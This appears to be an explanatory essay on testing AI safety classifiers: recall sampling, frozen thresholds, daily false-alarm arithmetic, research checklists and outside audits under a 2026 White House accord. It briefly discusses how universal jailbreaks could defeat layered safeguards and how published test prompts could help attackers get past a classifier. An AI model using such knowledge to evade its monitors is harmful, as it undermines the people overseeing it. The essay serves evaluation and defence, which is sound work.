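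Companies sometimes correct their system cards after publication. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) amended its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had described a grading change that wasn't yet part of the runs behind the published scores. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed that mistake. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. A smaller error remains in the gpt-oss-safeguard report, where two columns of a table on chat behaviour have the heading "gpt-oss-safeguard-120b", though one of them is presumably for the smaller model.

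### Six checks in order

A reviewer can start with the checks that need only the developer's existing results, then move on to those that need new data. Converting rates into daily counts takes minutes, but it comes fifth because it requires the company's own base rate.

| Check | Faults it catches | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish the four counts | Misnamed or impossible metrics, and scores no better than flagging everything | Almost nothing | Leakage, and any other fault that leaves the counts consistent |
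| 2. Freeze the threshold and version | Tuning on the test data, unannounced updates | Little, unless an old test needs repeating | Test data unlike the company's traffic |
| 3. Rerun on data from a new source | Leakage, dataset shortcuts, thresholds that don't transfer | Hundreds of new labels or more | Rare harms, and attackers who adapt |
| 4. Label a random sample of live traffic, including unflagged items | A wrong base rate, misses that nobody reported | Days to months of reviewing | Mistakes that reviewers share with the classifier |
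| 5. Convert rates into daily false alarms and misses | Error rates that look small but are unworkable | Minutes | Later changes in traffic |
| 6. Have outsiders repeat the test | Coding errors, favourable choices by the developer | The highest of the six | Anything outside the agreed scope |

The four counts also let readers calculate the uncertainty. If a guard catches 80% of the 400 harmful items in a test set, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

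Freezing has to cover everything that affects a verdict, including the policy text and the rule for unreadable outputs. This is harder when the guard keeps changing. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at the security company Sangfor that a team of AI agents retrains when staff confirm a new threat. Each update takes 16 to 24 hours, and the agents handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff taking over. A buyer who spent two weeks testing this guard could easily get results for a version that Sangfor had already replaced. The buyer can address this by keeping a fixed, private test set and running every new version on it before it goes live.

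With about 200 harmful items, the third check can estimate a recall of 90% to within four points at 95% confidence. The company's own data are the best source of these items, since Fomin's probes did much worse on datasets they hadn't been trained on. Test sets newer than the guard are another option. Ming and colleagues released nine for threats that emerged while the guard was in use, but those sets will lose their value once other developers train on them.

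A company can combine the third and fourth checks by running the classifier silently on a small part of its traffic. Kapoor and Narayanan say limited deployment is one of the most commonly recommended ways to detect leakage in engineering. They consider it unsuitable for scientific claims, where small differences in performance matter, but a company often needs only a rough idea of whether a product is good enough.

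### Sampling messages that the classifier did not flag

Suppose a company receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. It tries a guard with 70% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, like the more cautious of the two possible guards in the ToxicChat example. The guard flags 700 harmful messages and 4,995 harmless ones. The other 300 harmful messages are among the 994,305 it doesn't flag.

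Reviewing the flagged messages gives the company its true positives, $TP$. To estimate recall, it also has to label $n$ of the $U$ unflagged messages, chosen at random. If $m$ of them turn out to be harmful,

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{TP}{TP + U\,m/n}$$

The table shows how precise this estimate would be if each sample contained about the expected number of misses.

| Unflagged messages labelled | Harmful ones found | 95% range for recall | Reviewing time at 30 seconds each |
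|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 45% to 92% | 83 hours |
| 30,000 | 9 | 55% to 84% | 250 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 | 62% to 78% | 833 hours |

Two weeks of one person's work would therefore rule out a terrible recall but couldn't distinguish a mediocre guard from a good one.

Concentrating labels on messages that scored just below the threshold may not make the estimate of total misses more precise. Suppose half of the 300 misses are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages, and the company labels 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the rest. It would get a good estimate for the first group, but the standard error for the total would still be about 170 misses, the same as with a simple random sample of 10,000. This is because the remaining 974,305 messages contain the other 150 misses, and 5,000 labels would find only about one of them.

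Another shortcut estimates a classifier's recall by comparing it with a second classifier. If the second catches 600 harmful messages and the first catches 520 of those, the first classifier's recall is estimated at 520 / 600, or 87%. This works only if the two classifiers make independent mistakes. Suppose half of 1,000 harmful messages are obvious and both classifiers catch all of them, while each catches a random 20% of the subtle ones. Each would then catch 600 messages, 520 of them caught by both, so the estimate would be 87% when the true recall is 60%. Agarwal and colleagues reject a similar method that compares audits with appeals, because obvious errors are more likely to show up in both.

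Sangfor also searches unflagged traffic for kinds of harm that nobody has named yet. Its system converts each conversation into a vector and measures how far it is from the ten most similar training examples:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'} \big(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector for conversation $x$, and the sum runs over those ten examples. The system groups conversations with unusually high scores, and staff look at any group of at least 30. This can uncover a whole category of misses that would appear only once or twice in a random sample. Staff can't use it to estimate recall, because the conversations aren't a random sample. It would also miss harmful messages that resemble the training data.

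Even a large random sample can leave out relevant cases. OpenAI sampled uniformly for its GPT-5.6 forecast, but only from ChatGPT users who allow their data to improve its models, and it excluded conversations with images or audio. People who plan to misuse a chatbot may be less likely to share their data. Reviewers can also miss the same cases as the classifier. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a platform's auditors usually work from the same rulebook as the system they check, and a confidence interval covers only sampling error.

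### From error rates to a decision

With $N$ messages a day, a base rate of $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{daily false alarms} = N(1-\pi)f, \qquad \text{daily misses} = N\pi(1-r)$$

The table applies this to the two candidate guards with the same F1 on ToxicChat, assuming their error rates hold on the company's traffic.

| | Cautious guard | Sensitive guard |
|---|---|---|
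| Recall and false positive rate | 70%, 0.5% | 95%, 3.4% |
| F1 on ToxicChat | 79% | 79% |
| F1 on the company's traffic | 21% | 5% |
| Harmful messages missed per day | 300 | 50 |
| False alarms per day | 5,000 | 34,000 |
| Time to review all flags, at 30 seconds each | 47 hours | 291 hours |

The sensitive guard catches 250 more harmful messages a day and raises about 29,000 more false alarms, or 116 for each extra catch. It is the better choice only if missing a harmful message is at least 116 times as bad as a false alarm. That is unlikely for mild insults but plausible for help with a biological weapon. The cautious guard has the higher F1 on the company's traffic in both cases, because F1 does not depend on how serious the harm is.

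The same reasoning sets the threshold for a single guard. Lowering it a little raises recall by $\Delta r$ and the false positive rate by $\Delta f$, which is worthwhile as long as

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\Delta f}{\pi\,\Delta r} < \frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}}$$

OpenAI says in its safety report on gpt-oss-safeguard that the model is too slow to run on all of a platform's content. With its own similar system, the company uses smaller classifiers to decide which items to check. If the small classifier forwards 90% of harmful items and the large one catches 90% of those, the combined recall is 81%. A published score for the large model alone would not show buyers this loss.

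Average recall is less useful for a release decision, because the worst attackers aren't average users. OpenAI argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards can stop an attacker at any of them. If recall is 90% at each of three steps and misses are independent, an attacker would complete the chain once in 1,000 tries. But a jailbreak that works at one step may well work at the others, and an attacker with a reliable one could complete the chain nearly every time. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for such universal jailbreaks. Besides the classifier's recall, a reviewer deciding on release needs to know what that search found and how quickly OpenAI fixed it.

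### Model info sheets and REFORMS

Checklists can catch faults before publication with much less work. The model info sheet, which Kapoor and Narayanan introduced in 2023, has 21 questions about leakage. Researchers must explain, for example, how they kept training and test data apart during every processing step, why each input would be available in real use, and why the test data represent the population they make claims about.

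A question about processing steps might have exposed the leak in Badjatiya and colleagues' word vectors. It would probably not have helped Agrawal and Awekar, because they would presumably have repeated their paper's mistaken description of the copied posts. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the sheets cover only leakage and can't prevent false claims, and that checking the answers requires a reproducible analysis.

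REFORMS, a 2024 checklist for research that uses machine learning, is broader than a model info sheet. Its 32 questions also cover the study's goals, data quality, choice of metrics, uncertainty, and how far the findings apply. It would therefore prompt researchers to think about unsuitable metrics and missing confidence intervals. Both checklists are for scientific studies, so a company would have to add questions about live traffic, harm policies and the workload from false alarms.

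There is little evidence that model info sheets reduce errors. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the sheets would have revealed the leakage in all four faulty papers on civil wars, but they already knew about the errors from studying the code. In a fairer test, a random half of authors would fill in a sheet, and reviewers who don't know which half did so would look for faults in everyone's code.

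Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft opinions for an additional quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often cases came back after a further appeal. Legal opinions are very different from classifier tests, but the result is a reason to measure whether a checklist works before relying on it.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

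Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company is to set up controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

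The accord had no dates until December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

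None of these accounts mentions classifier metrics. A classifier that blocks biology requests could reasonably count as one of the controls, and an auditor would then have to assess whether it works. But the auditor could do this by confirming that the classifier runs on every request, without measuring its recall. The December statement describes the controls mainly in terms of models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways, so classifiers for users' requests may not be the priority.

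Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and customers could mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for a general endorsement. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the point about the scope of reports is correct.

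SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an outside assessment of what the model can do in biology. OpenAI's biological risk classifiers were off during the tests so that SecureBio could examine the model more deeply. This was a sensible way to measure the model's abilities, but it provides no evidence about how well the classifiers work. A reader who knew only that outsiders had tested the model's biological risks before release could easily think the tests had covered the classifiers.

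An audit that covered classifiers would need to report the version and threshold tested and the four counts, and let the auditor draw the sample of live traffic. It would also need to be repeated. Desai welcomes a new certification scheme for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. Quarterly retesting may be enough for a classifier that rarely changes, but Sangfor's guard could go through dozens of versions between tests.

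### Secrecy, cost and gaming

Developers may object that detailed results help attackers. Publishing the test prompts with the classifier's verdicts would help them, since they could copy the prompts that got through, but the four counts for a whole test set reveal much less. Counts for each type of harm show where the classifier is weakest, so a developer might reasonably give those only to an auditor. In modelling competitions, as Kapoor and Narayanan describe them, an impartial third party holds the test data and scores the entries. Under the same arrangement, a developer could keep its classifier private, an auditor could keep the prompts private, and everyone could see the overall counts.

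Complete secrecy makes a result impossible to check. The Cato Institute (2026) makes this complaint about a separate government framework for testing advanced models. The framework's criteria and evaluators are not public, so outside scholars have to take the government's and the companies' word for the results. The audits under the accord could have the same problem if the companies publish only that they passed.

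Cost is a better reason to skip some checks. Labelling 100,000 messages takes one person about five months, and Desai warns that expensive assessments could exclude smaller developers. But publishing the counts, freezing the threshold and calculating daily numbers cost almost nothing for a company of any size. Companies that use the same guard could also share the cost of testing it on new data, although each would still have to sample its own traffic. A forum that wants to filter insults probably needs only the inexpensive checks and a small sample of unflagged posts. A developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon has much less excuse for skipping the expensive checks.

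A company can also game any required metric by moving the threshold to improve either recall or the false positive rate at the other's expense. Requiring both rates at one frozen threshold prevents this. The company might still train on material that resembles the test, but this is harder if the auditor collects the test items after the freeze.

Evaluators can also get a good result by choosing the target after they see the data, or by counting reversals by date. The method of Agarwal and colleagues requires matching reversals to removals. If a platform instead divided this month's reversals by this month's removals, a sudden surge in removals would lower its apparent error rate, because most appeals against those removals would not have arrived yet.
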